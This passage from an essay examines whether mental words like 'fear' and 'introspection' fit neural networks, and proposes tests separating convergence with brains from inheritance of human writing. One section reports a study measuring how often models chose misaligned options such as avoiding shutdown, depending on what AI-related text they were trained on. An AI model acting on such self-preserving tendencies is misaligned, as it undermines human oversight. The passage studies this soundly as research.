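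Read the Sequences, a collection of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses another of his examples. A program that contains IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) seems to contain knowledge about happiness. It is much less impressive if STATE-OF-MIND is renamed, giving IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073). If every name were changed, nobody could tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers.

Interpretability researchers are in a better position than McDermott's programmers, because they usually measure a pattern before naming it. They named Claude's "afraid" vector after the stories used to produce it, and if someone deleted the label, another researcher could recover it by running similar stories through the model. But the measurement only justifies a name like "the direction in which activity on stories about fear differs from the average". Shortening that to "fear" makes a further claim, which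 needs its own evidence.

### Words borrowed in both directions

Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, point out that AI and brain science have borrowed words from each other. AI took "learning", "memory" and "neuron" from the study of brains, while brain science took "encoding", "channel" and "information processing" from computing. John McCarthy recalled in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to get money for a summer study in 1956.

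Floridi and Nobre's main example is "attention". In psychology, the word means giving priority to signals that matter for what a person or animal is doing, while in a transformer it is just a set of weights on earlier tokens. They consider the similarity superficial. The study by Pinier and colleagues also gives some reason for caution, because the attention heads that picked out the items people looked at most contributed little to the models' answers.

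The words that neuroscientists and engineers borrow from each other are a particular danger for claims of convergence. If neuroscientists say that a brain area "encodes" position and engineers say the same of a network layer, readers can mistake the shared verb for evidence that both groups found the same thing.

Still, the history of a word doesn't show that it is wrong today. Floridi and Nobre note that "alcohol" comes from an Arabic name for a metallic powder used as eyeliner, and no chemist is misled by that. They end with the hope that the vocabulary of AI will become as harmless as "horsepower". To sell steam engines, James Watt measured how fast a horse could lift a weight, but nobody now thinks the term means that a motor works like a horse. Horsepower is harmless because it has an exact definition, 550 foot-pounds per second. Attention in a transformer also has an exact definition,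 but nobody has yet agreed on one for "fear" or "introspection" in a network.

### The same dispute about animals

Biologists have had a similar argument. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, in 1882 George Romanes, a friend of Darwin's, described scorpions that attempted suicide and foxes that took revenge. Some years later a horse called Clever Hans became famous for tapping out the answers to sums. An investigation found that he was responding to the faces and posture of his questioners.

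The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule against such mistakes in 1894. Under *Morgan's canon*, we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan had watched his terrier Tony discover by accident that he could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head, and then slowly get better at it. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought that the dog understood latches. Morgan later added that the canon doesn't rule out a higher faculty when there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

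The behaviourists who came after him went much further and excluded mental states from science. This led to errors of its own. Gibbons live in trees and their hands are bad at picking things up off the ground, so they seemed unable to use tools until someone hung the tools from a branch. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word *anthropodenial* for ruling out in advance that animals share traits with us.

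In the 1980s, Gordon Burghardt suggested a middle course called *critical anthropomorphism*. A researcher imagines the animal's situation, using what is known about its senses, habitat and evolutionary past, and treats the result as a hypothesis to test. Critics such as Clive Wynne consider this unscientific. Burghardt replied that the method is meant to generate hypotheses, not confirm them. The equivalent for a network would start from its training data, objective and architecture, so a researcher imagining themselves in a language model's place would also have to imagine having learned only to predict text.

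### The argument from shared ancestry

The philosopher Elliott Sober noticed that Morgan's canon can conflict with another kind of simplicity. Suppose people and chimpanzees both comfort a companion who has lost a fight, and people do it out of empathy. If chimpanzees also do it out of empathy, one mechanism inherited from a common ancestor is enough to explain both cases, whereas any other reason would require evolution to have produced a second mechanism. For close relatives, the simpler explanation may therefore be the one that attributes a more sophisticated mental capacity to the animal.

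Some invented numbers show what the ancestor contributes. Assume it was equally likely to have had empathy or some other mechanism, and that each lineage had a 95% chance of keeping whichever it started with and a 5% chance of switching to the other. Since people have empathy, the ancestor had it with a probability of 95%. The probability that chimpanzees have it is then

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.91

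Without a common ancestor, learning about people would tell us nothing about chimpanzees, and the probability would stay at 50%.

Neural networks share no ancestor with people. Even octopuses, as Asterisk points out, share more evolutionary heritage with us than language models do. Sober's argument therefore doesn't support inferring that a network works like a person because it behaves like one.

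For language models, human writing could partly take the place of a shared ancestor. A trait can pass from people to a model through text, so knowing that people have it raises the probability that the model has it too. But text transmits what people do with a trait much more reliably than how they do it. Any likeness explained this way is inherited from data, so it would count against convergence.

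A demanding problem with few solutions could also substitute for ancestry. It would support both likeness and independence, but only if someone has shown that the solutions are few. The best substitute may be to rely less on arguments of this kind. Sober needed ancestry because nobody could change a chimpanzee's empathy to see what happened, but researchers can make that sort of change in a network.

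### The case for using mental words

Defenders of mental vocabulary reply that critics hold machines to a standard people don't meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this *anthropofabulation*, comparing other minds with an inflated picture of our own. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the right-most pair, more than chose any other, yet no shopper gave its position as a reason. A language model that gives a false account of how it reached an answer does badly, but no worse than those shoppers did.

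Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf distinguish two forms of *anthropocentric bias* in judgements of language models. The first is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability, when something else may have caused the failure. GPT-3 often got arithmetic word problems wrong until people added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which let it write out intermediate results. The second is dismissing a success because the model's method differs from ours.

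They are right about abilities. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add even though it doesn't carry the 1. But the convergence argument is that a network has the same function as a brain, and by the criterion for premise 2, using a different method counts against that. It isn't biased to say that Claude can add but doesn't do it the way a child does.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise people who dismiss language models as "just" predicting the next token. They joke that, by the same reasoning, humans are "just next-child producers", since natural selection rewarded only reproduction. A simple objective can produce a complicated system. They also suggest that models may acquire human-like goals by modelling the people whose writing they predict. Such goals would be inherited from the data, however, so they would not support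 convergence.

Another defence is to define mental terms by what a state does. In 1979 McCarthy proposed ascribing mental qualities to machines separately, "instead of bundling them in a concept of mind", as quoted in *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*. He was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, provided nobody inferred that it also had hopes. This horsepower solution works as long as everyone keeps to the definition, which is hard with words people use every day about each other.

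Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* offers a more relaxed test. We take this stance when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves better by asking what it wants to capture than by studying its circuits. For Dennett, if a system's behaviour is reliably and richly predictable in this way, it really has beliefs, in the only sense that matters. The stance can justify using a mental word, but it can't establish premise 2, because two chess programs with quite different internals may be equally easy to predict from what they "want".

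### Introspection as a test case

Introspection shows how these arguments work out in practice, because researchers have studied it closely and disagree about the word. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes experiments that Anthropic first reported in 2025. He counts a model's description of its own state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

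- **Accuracy.** The description is correct.
- **Grounding.** If the state were different, the description would change.
- **Internality.** The model doesn't work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't merely blurt the state out.

A model that says "I am thinking about love" might fail the last one, because it could have begun with a stock phrase and then completed it with whichever word was most active.

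Lindsey therefore asked a less direct question. He made a vector for a word such as "bread" by recording the model's activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes before mentioning the word and then named the concept correctly.

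Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's two most capable models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the company's released models claimed to detect one. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no did not increase the number of yes answers. In one odd failure, with "ocean" injected, the reply denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

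A second experiment was closer to a model's ordinary use. Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it apologised and called it an accident. If he had injected the concept "bread" into its activity before the forced answer, it more often said the answer was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the concept after the answer did not have this effect. The model apparently checked its earlier activity to decide whether the word was its own.

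Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable and that he has not directly shown the fourth criterion. Later experiments mostly concern that gap.

### What the later controls found

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the first experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen detected an injection in 54% of coherent replies and Llama in 32%, with no false alarms in a few dozen control trials. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. 75% of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models could partly identify the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

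They also asked Qwen questions that resembled the original one but had absurd premises. At one of its best layers, the injected model answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the original question. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

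Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raised a different problem. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activity" and "something about my current state is unusual" were always true together. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these as injections, even after being instructed to tell the two apart. The researchers could not test the Claude models Lindsey used.

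Singh and colleagues also argue that accuracy alone can never show whether a system represents anything about itself. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activity passed a threshold. It would report injections accurately without any such representation.

The mechanism is more complicated than that rule. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces it in Google's Gemma 3 27B. By default, a set of "gate" features pushes the model towards answering no. An injection activates very many other features, each sensitive to disturbance in its own direction. Together, these suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the gates to their undisturbed activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depends on largely separate features in later layers.

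The same study found that the ability comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma answered yes about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. In OLMo, a model whose training stages are all public, the ability first appeared when developers trained it to prefer one answer over another. This training worked on nearly any subject, so nobody seems to have taught the model to introspect. Removing Gemma's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

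Some results favour a richer description. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts only into an earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model. The model usually denied the injections, but its middle layers contained a clear signal of them. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms barely increased. Its answers then carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes the model more likely to name it even without recognising the injection, so some of this information may not come from recognition.

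Other researchers ask the model which of several sentences contained the injection, rather than whether there was one. A general tendency to say yes doesn't help the model choose among sentences, as *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) explains. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components that affect whether a model reports an injection and others that affect which position it reports, and interprets them as a functional form of metacognition. However, a detector of unusual activity that also registers location would produce the same reports.

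Controls can also be too weak in less obvious ways. Researchers often compare a concept vector with a random vector of the same size, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that two equally large disturbances may damage the model's processing by different amounts, so the model might be reacting to the damage rather than to the concept.

At least three less human descriptions therefore compete with "introspection":

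| Description | What it explains well | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| A disturbed model says yes to strange questions | The hands and the cow | Why the real question gets more yeses at some layers |
| The model detects that its activity is unusual | Detection without identification, and confusion with odd prompts | How it sometimes names the right concept |
| The injected concept becomes easier to say | Correct names, especially late in a reply | Yeses that come before any mention of the concept |

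Together, the last two explain most of the results on injected thoughts, but not obviously the forced "bread" result, in which the model compared a word with its own earlier activity.

### The translation test

McDermott's renaming trick can serve as a test for any claim of this kind. A reader can restate the finding without the mental word, using only what the experiments measured, and then list the predictions that the word supported but the restatement doesn't. If there are none, the word was convenient shorthand. If there are some and experiments have confirmed them, the restatement left out too much and the word is justified. Any predictions that are untested or have failed show how far the word goes beyond the evidence.

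For injected thoughts, the restatement might be: "In some post-trained models, an unusual disturbance in the middle layers suppresses features that favour the answer no, so the model more often reports an injected thought. The injected concept also becomes more likely to appear in the reply." Here is what it leaves out:

| Prediction that "introspection" adds | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The model can tell what the state is about | Weak, since most wrong guesses in Qwen were "apple" |
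| It can tell a change inside it from a strange prompt | Four open models often failed |
| It is reporting on itself in particular | Holds at some layers only |
| It uses the ability without being asked to introspect | Some support from the forced answers |
| The ability extends to other internal states | Failed for pain states in one set of tests |

The last row comes from *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), which put models into a state associated with pain that changed their behaviour. Training could teach a model to name the state without error. Without such training, models asked about the state reported it almost no more often than in matched controls, and the one exception was an excess of 2.2 percentage points. This is a serious difference from people, who can usually report a pain that is changing how they behave.

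"Introspection" therefore implies more than these models do, and "detecting and reporting unusual activity" better describes what most of the experiments found. The results with forced answers justify a slightly stronger description, perhaps "checking an output against an earlier plan". If we applied the test to Claude's emotion vectors, we would keep the finding that the "desperate" vector affects cheating but drop the prediction that the state lasts the way a fright does in a person.

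The comparison also depends on what people do when they introspect. Lederman and Mahowald note that a mechanism that registers something odd and then guesses at the content resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of human self-knowledge. If that account is right, models may be more like us than the table suggests, because the table uses a flattering definition of introspection. Even so, this similarity would not be good evidence of convergence. Lindsey points out that training data include many demonstrations of introspection, and no one has shown what problem the mechanism solved for the model.

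### Describing people as language models

The opposite mistake is to apply a description that fits language models to people. When critics called the models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability, some people replied that perhaps humans are no more than that. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in Big Think's *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is*, warns that this view risks "mechanizing our minds" and ignores lived experience and what we are made of.

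Inferring how people work from how models work has the same flaw as the reverse inference. Language models produce fluent sentences by predicting tokens, but it doesn't follow that people produce them that way. Brains may well make predictions, and several serious theories of perception hold that they do, but those theories depend on evidence from experiments with people and animals, and a chatbot's fluency adds little to that evidence.

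The translation test applies here too. Someone who says a forgetful friend has "run out of context window", and means it literally, predicts that the friend has lost the earliest part of the conversation completely and kept the rest word for word. But people lose the wording of what they heard within seconds and may remember the gist for years.

This error damages the convergence argument as much as ordinary anthropomorphism does. Premise 2 compares a network with a brain, and a researcher can make the two appear to match by describing either one in terms taken from the other. If neuroscientists call working memory a "context window" and engineers then report that language models have working memory, the likeness they report will come from their own choice of words.

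## Tests that separate convergence from its rivals

Careful wording keeps a claim of likeness honest, but it can't show where the likeness came from. Convergence, imposed structure, inheritance from data and projection can all lead researchers to report the same feature. The four accounts differ in what they predict when someone changes the network, its training or the way people examine it:

| Test | Convergence | Imposed structure | Inheritance from data | Projection |
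|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the trained weights with random ones | Feature disappears | Stays if the architecture caused it | Disappears | Researchers may still "find" it |
| Keep the problem, vary the design | Stays | Depends on one or a few choices | Stays if the data stay the same | Depends on the method of measurement |
| Keep the design, remove the problem | Disappears | Stays | Stays if the human examples do | Researchers may still "find" it |
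| Keep the problem, remove the human examples | Stays | Stays | Disappears or weakens | Researchers may still "find" it |
| Disable the proposed mechanism | Specific loss of ability | Same | Same | No specific loss |
| Ask people to name it without knowing the hypothesis | They choose a similar name | Same | Same | Their names vary |
| Predict something new about brains | Succeeds | Succeeds where the design copied the brain | Succeeds where human writing reveals the answer | No better than chance |

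A test can separate two accounts only if their predictions differ. For example, disabling the mechanism can expose projection, but it can't distinguish the other three accounts, because a function works the same way whatever its origin. No single test in the table isolates convergence, so a good case for it needs several. Each test also needs several networks with different random starting weights, since a feature that appears in only some of them may be a coincidence.

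### Controls without training

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons, it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights. In one demonstration, a simple probe could partly tell positive from negative film reviews using the activity of an untrained language model.

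Researchers can randomise all of a network's weights to see what the architecture produces by itself, or keep the trained token embeddings and randomise everything else to see what was already present in the embeddings. Partly trained copies show when in training a feature appeared.

Even features that are easy to name may not result from training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extracted features from language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another language model described each feature and used the description to identify the words that activated it. In many settings, this second model did about as well with features from random networks as with features from trained ones. A random network still receives different numbers for different words, so a feature that responds to one word is easy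 to find and describe. Training did make features more abstract. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random networks they mostly remained tied to one or a few.

A stricter control for language models replaces the network with a simple record of which words occur together. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied this control to several published findings, including Claude's emotion vectors. The original stories were unavailable, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model had written about 12 emotions from the same instructions, which forbade naming the emotion. Each word had one fixed vector, and each story was the average of its words' vectors, so word order had no effect. Given two stories about different emotions, this method ranked them correctly 84–88% of the time.

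Detecting an emotion in a model's activity is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned more than which words go together. Barenholtz acknowledges that the control doesn't explain the steering results, because a list of word vectors has no behaviour to steer.

Alignment that appears only after training doesn't establish convergence either. *Topoformer* (2025) compared a language model with the human language network and found clear alignment after training, but only weak and statistically insignificant alignment before it. The architecture alone therefore probably doesn't explain the alignment. But inheritance from human writing would produce the same result, since an untrained model has not yet learned anything from that writing.

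### Changing the design or the problem

Sweeps over architecture, objective and target coding test more thoroughly whether design choices imposed a feature. The grid-cell sweep weakened the case for convergence because thousands of networks learned path integration without developing grid cells. A sweep in which the feature nearly always appears is harder to interpret, because all the networks may share a choice that nobody thought to vary. For instance, if every network in the grid-cell sweep had used the same surround targets, the sweep could not have shown that the targets mattered.

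The reverse test keeps the design and removes the problem. In the simulated fish example, researchers would keep the network and its rewards but program the pike never to return. If the fish still stayed hidden after the pike had gone, the pike's return could not be the reason. The new task has to be about as difficult as the old one, or the network may lose the feature because it has learned less.

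*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) reports that networks that learned only from rewards did not organise language as human brains do, but networks that also had to predict did. This suggests that prediction matters more than success at the task. But models that learn from human writing would also inherit human traits through prediction, so removing it removes two possible causes at once, prediction itself and inheritance from the text. To separate them, researchers have to change what the model predicts.

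### Intervening on the mechanism

Removing almost anything from a network can make it perform worse, so an ablation needs a matched control. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models while the models judged whether tweets were positive or negative. This lowered accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing eight random directions did. The emotion directions apparently contributed to accuracy, but much less than one might expect from the word "emotion". Khan and colleagues don't claim to have found a specifically emotional mechanism.

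An ablation can also fail to reveal a function that the network has. If two pathways can each perform the function, disabling one may not affect performance. Unchanged performance is therefore evidence for projection only if the researchers have looked for a second pathway.

Swapping activity between inputs is usually more informative, but this test can be too easy to pass. Researchers need a map that translates the network's activity into the variables of the proposed mechanism, such as "carry a 1". They copy the value of one variable from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and check whether the output changes as it should under that mechanism. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. In one experiment,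 they found maps that let language models with random weights pass the test every time, on a task those models could not perform.

A causal test therefore can't rule out projection if the map is flexible enough. Researchers can guard against this by choosing a simple kind of map in advance, usually a linear one, and running the same test on random networks. This objection applies less to the swaps in Claude's J-space because they used word directions from a fixed procedure and did not fit a new map to each answer.

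*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes an experiment that directly reduces a language model's similarity to the brain. One version of the model is trained so that its activity predicts brain recordings poorly, while preserving its ability to predict text. A comparison model goes through similar training but keeps its similarity to the brain. Differences between the two can show whether the brain-like information is useful, but not how the model acquired it.

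### Removing the human examples

Premise 5 is that the network did not learn the function from the products of minds that already have it. The most direct test is to train a new model without those products. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the largest experiment of this kind, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-humans negatively, and replaced them with other documents from the same collection. The removed documents made up 9.30% of the main pretraining text.

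They then gave the models scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, meaning that the AI would do something its developers didn't want, such as avoid being shut down:

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions based on articles | Misaligned choices, questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
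| Stories and articles about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The models had learned this tendency partly from what people write about AI. The filtered model still chose the misaligned option fairly often, which could reflect text that the filter missed, human self-interest in the remaining text, or weak preferences, since a model choosing at random would choose it half the time. The study demonstrates the method well, but misalignment is not a function that evolved in brains.

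A similar experiment on fear would be much harder, because text can teach a function without mentioning it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, demonstrated this for grammar. One of their test sentences was "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", which a model should prefer to the version ending in "herself". They trained models of about 67 million parameters on Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical patterns like this one. For each pattern, they:

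1. estimated how much every training sentence influenced the model's preference for the grammatical version;
2. set aside the sentences that contained the pattern;
3. removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text;
4. trained a new model from the same starting weights.

Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when random sentences of similar length and word frequency were removed. For the five patterns common enough to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples reduced accuracy less than removing the same amount of indirect evidence.

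Deleting "fear" and "afraid" from the training data would leave much of what teaches a model about fear, such as stories in which a character takes the long way round to avoid a threat. A fear-like function that survived this filter would therefore be only weak evidence of convergence. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that models usually still handle a grammatical construction after researchers have removed every direct example of it.

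Stricter filters create another problem by changing the makeup of the remaining text. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) notes that deleting many ordinary questions makes those containing "wanna" a larger share of what remains. Deleting all fiction about frightened people might also weaken a model's grasp of stories, plans or dialogue. A fair experiment would need a second model trained on text from which an equal amount of unrelated material had been deleted.

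*pretraining an llm without mentions of consciousness*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, includes a control of this kind: a second model trained on text filtered to remove mentions of a different philosophical concept. Commenters suggested "love" as the concept. The proposal's estimate of the computing cost for a sufficiently large experiment is $3–30 million. One commenter had already trained models of about 3 billion parameters for a similar project, but had no results to report and was struggling to make the filters catch everything.

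Nobody appears to have published such a test for emotion vectors, introspection, the J-space or the separation of different kinds of reasoning. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) lists as future work a related experiment to find out which training text improves reasoning about other people's minds.

Tracing where a phrase entered the training data takes fewer resources than training new models. For *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) searched the training data of two families of small open models for statements in which an AI denies being conscious. The standard denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of example conversations that developers used afterwards. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. The method works well for wording, but a function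 such as tracking danger has no characteristic phrase to search for.

### A feasible test without human writing

It may be easier to leave out human writing altogether. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained a transformer on grids of cells that change according to a rule, much like those in the computer simulation *Game of Life*. Each sequence had its own randomly generated rule, so the transformer had to work out the rule to predict what came next. They then trained it on ordinary text, which it learned up to 1.6 times as fast as a transformer that started from random weights. Most of the benefit came from its attention layers.

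Some machinery that is useful for language can therefore develop without language. Lee and colleagues did not look for a workspace, but a similar approach could test whether a J-space depends on human writing. A program could generate puzzles in arbitrary symbols, each requiring the network to keep a running count. In one version, many kinds of question would depend on the count, but the count itself would never be the answer. In the other, the count would determine only where each puzzle ended, like the character count that normally stays outside Claude's J-space.

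Researchers would train several transformers on each version and use the J-lens to see whether the count entered the J-space. If convergence is responsible, the count should enter only when many questions depend on it. It should enter in both versions if the transformer design is responsible, and in neither if human writing is. Researchers would then swap one count for another to test whether the network used it. A negative result would be hard to interpret in very small networks, which might lack the capacity for a J-space, so the experiment should include networks of the same size trained on human text.

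### Blind naming

Someone who expects to find fear in a network is more likely to call an ambiguous feature "fear". Expectations affect experts too. In *DECODE* (2026), one expert read a suggested label, "missing", before looking at the text that activated a feature. The expert searched for that word, found few matches and judged the label inadequate. After looking more closely, the expert found paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict. The same thing happened with two other features.

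To test whether Claude's "afraid" vector is well named, researchers could show people passages that activate it, mixed with passages that activate random directions, and ask for a short description of each set. The participants would not know that the study concerned emotions. If most of them wrote "danger" or "medical emergency" instead of "fear", the evidence would not support the original name.

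Blind judgements are practical at scale. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image-generating model, collected judgements on 4,099 pairs of pictures from before and after an intervention. The judges did not know which intervention had produced a picture, and they chose from answers fixed in advance. On items with three judges, pairwise agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.71–0.80. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) cut the estimated cost of a large study of this kind from $108,000 to $720, partly by choosing more carefully which examples to show.

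Researchers also need to choose which features to examine without knowing what they resemble. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) traced all 4,065 features in one layer of a model of cell biology. Only 53.8% had a known biological meaning, and the features with the most connections were no more likely to have one. A study that examined only features with a known meaning would have missed many of the most connected ones. Similarly, researchers who look only for functions known from brains will overestimate how brain-like a network is.

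Blind naming doesn't prevent anthropomorphism, because people who readily see minds in machines will do so even without knowing the hypothesis, and they may all make the same mistake. Their agreement on a description shows that it fits what activates a feature, but doesn't show what the feature does.

### Predictions made in advance

A network that shares a function with the brain should help predict things about the brain that nobody has measured yet. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, applied a similar test to behaviour. They gave 41 language models stories about a character who may not know that an object has moved. The models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the text said "John thinks" than when it said "John looks in the". The researchers then tested people and found the same bias.

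This is better evidence of a likeness than a match with existing data, because the researchers could not have adjusted the prediction to fit the result. But inheritance predicts the same result just as well, because the models learned from text people wrote, and people who have this bias probably show it in their writing.

A prediction can favour convergence over inheritance only if it concerns something that human writing is unlikely to reveal. The separation of reasoning domains could be tested this way, because researchers have not yet tested many of Han and colleagues' 46 tasks on the corresponding brain networks. They could use the models' neurons to predict which brain network each untested task will activate, publish the predictions, and then scan people doing the tasks. They should also record the predictions of a simpler rule, such as grouping tasks by the words in their instructions.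 The most informative tasks would be those on which the two sets of predictions differ.

The record needs to show whether a prediction came before the finding. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) italicizes the findings that arrived after its first draft, so readers can tell them from the earlier proposals. Those proposals used a theory of the brain to predict what would happen in a model. Using the model to predict new brain recordings would be a stronger test of the model's value to neuroscience.

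### Weighing a result

A calculation with invented numbers shows how to combine such evidence. Suppose researchers find a brain-like feature in a language model and initially consider inheritance the most likely explanation. They train models with many different designs on the same human text, and the feature appears in at least 80% of them. For each account, we multiply its initial probability by the probability that it gave to this result, then divide by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 100%:

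| Account | Initial probability | Probability of the result on this account | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 29% |
| Imposed structure | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 7% |
| Inheritance from data | 40% | 0.6 | 0.24 | 59% |
| Projection | 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 5% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.41 | 100% |

Convergence has become more likely only because imposed structure and projection have become less likely. Inheritance is still twice as likely as convergence, as it was before the sweep, because the result was equally probable under both.

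Now suppose the researchers had shown only that a probe could detect the feature in the original model, and that this result had a probability of 0.9 under every account. The products would be 0.18, 0.27, 0.36 and 0.09, with a total of 0.90. Dividing each product by the total gives the initial probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 10% again, so the finding, even if correct, would not be evidence about where the feature came from.

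A data-removal test could help decide between convergence and inheritance. If the feature survived the removal, and this was five times as likely under convergence as under inheritance, the odds of convergence over inheritance would rise from 1:2 to 5:2. The factor of five would be reasonable only if the filter had removed the indirect evidence as well as the obvious words.

### Counting independent cases

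Agreement among several networks is stronger evidence than a result from one only if the networks are independent, as with lineages in evolution. Three independent sweeps like the one in the example would favour convergence over imposed structure by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 to 1. If the networks all shared the feature's real cause, such as a design choice that no sweep varied, the ratio would stay close to the 6 to 1 from a single sweep.

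Most of today's language models are transformers, and they learn from much of the same web text. They may also learn from one another's output. Šekrst notes that OLMo 2's pretraining text includes conversations with AI assistants, while Pythia's dates from before such assistants were widely available.

Comparing models' mistakes shows how much the models have in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers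 controlled for company and architecture.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. That could itself be a form of convergence, in which the same features of a question mislead different systems. But shared training data would also produce this agreement, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. A standard formula gives the number of independent sources that would be as informative, on average, as n sources whose errors all have a correlation of ρ:

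effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For three models with ρ = 0.77, this is 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1 / 0.77, or about 1.3. With a correlation of 0.2, three forecasters would be worth 2.1. These values illustrate the problem but do not measure how independently models develop their internal features. Forecasting errors can also match because an event was unpredictable. For example, if three forecasters each give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be identical.

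Counting models would overstate the evidence for convergence in the emotion results. van der Ben and colleagues found a valence axis in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B after Anthropic had found one in Claude. These replications make it less likely that the axis was peculiar to Claude. They add little evidence that it arose independently of human writing, because all three language models learned from text in which people describe pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Finding a similar axis in a network with a different design, trained in a simulated world without human text, would add more evidence of convergence than finding one in many more language models.
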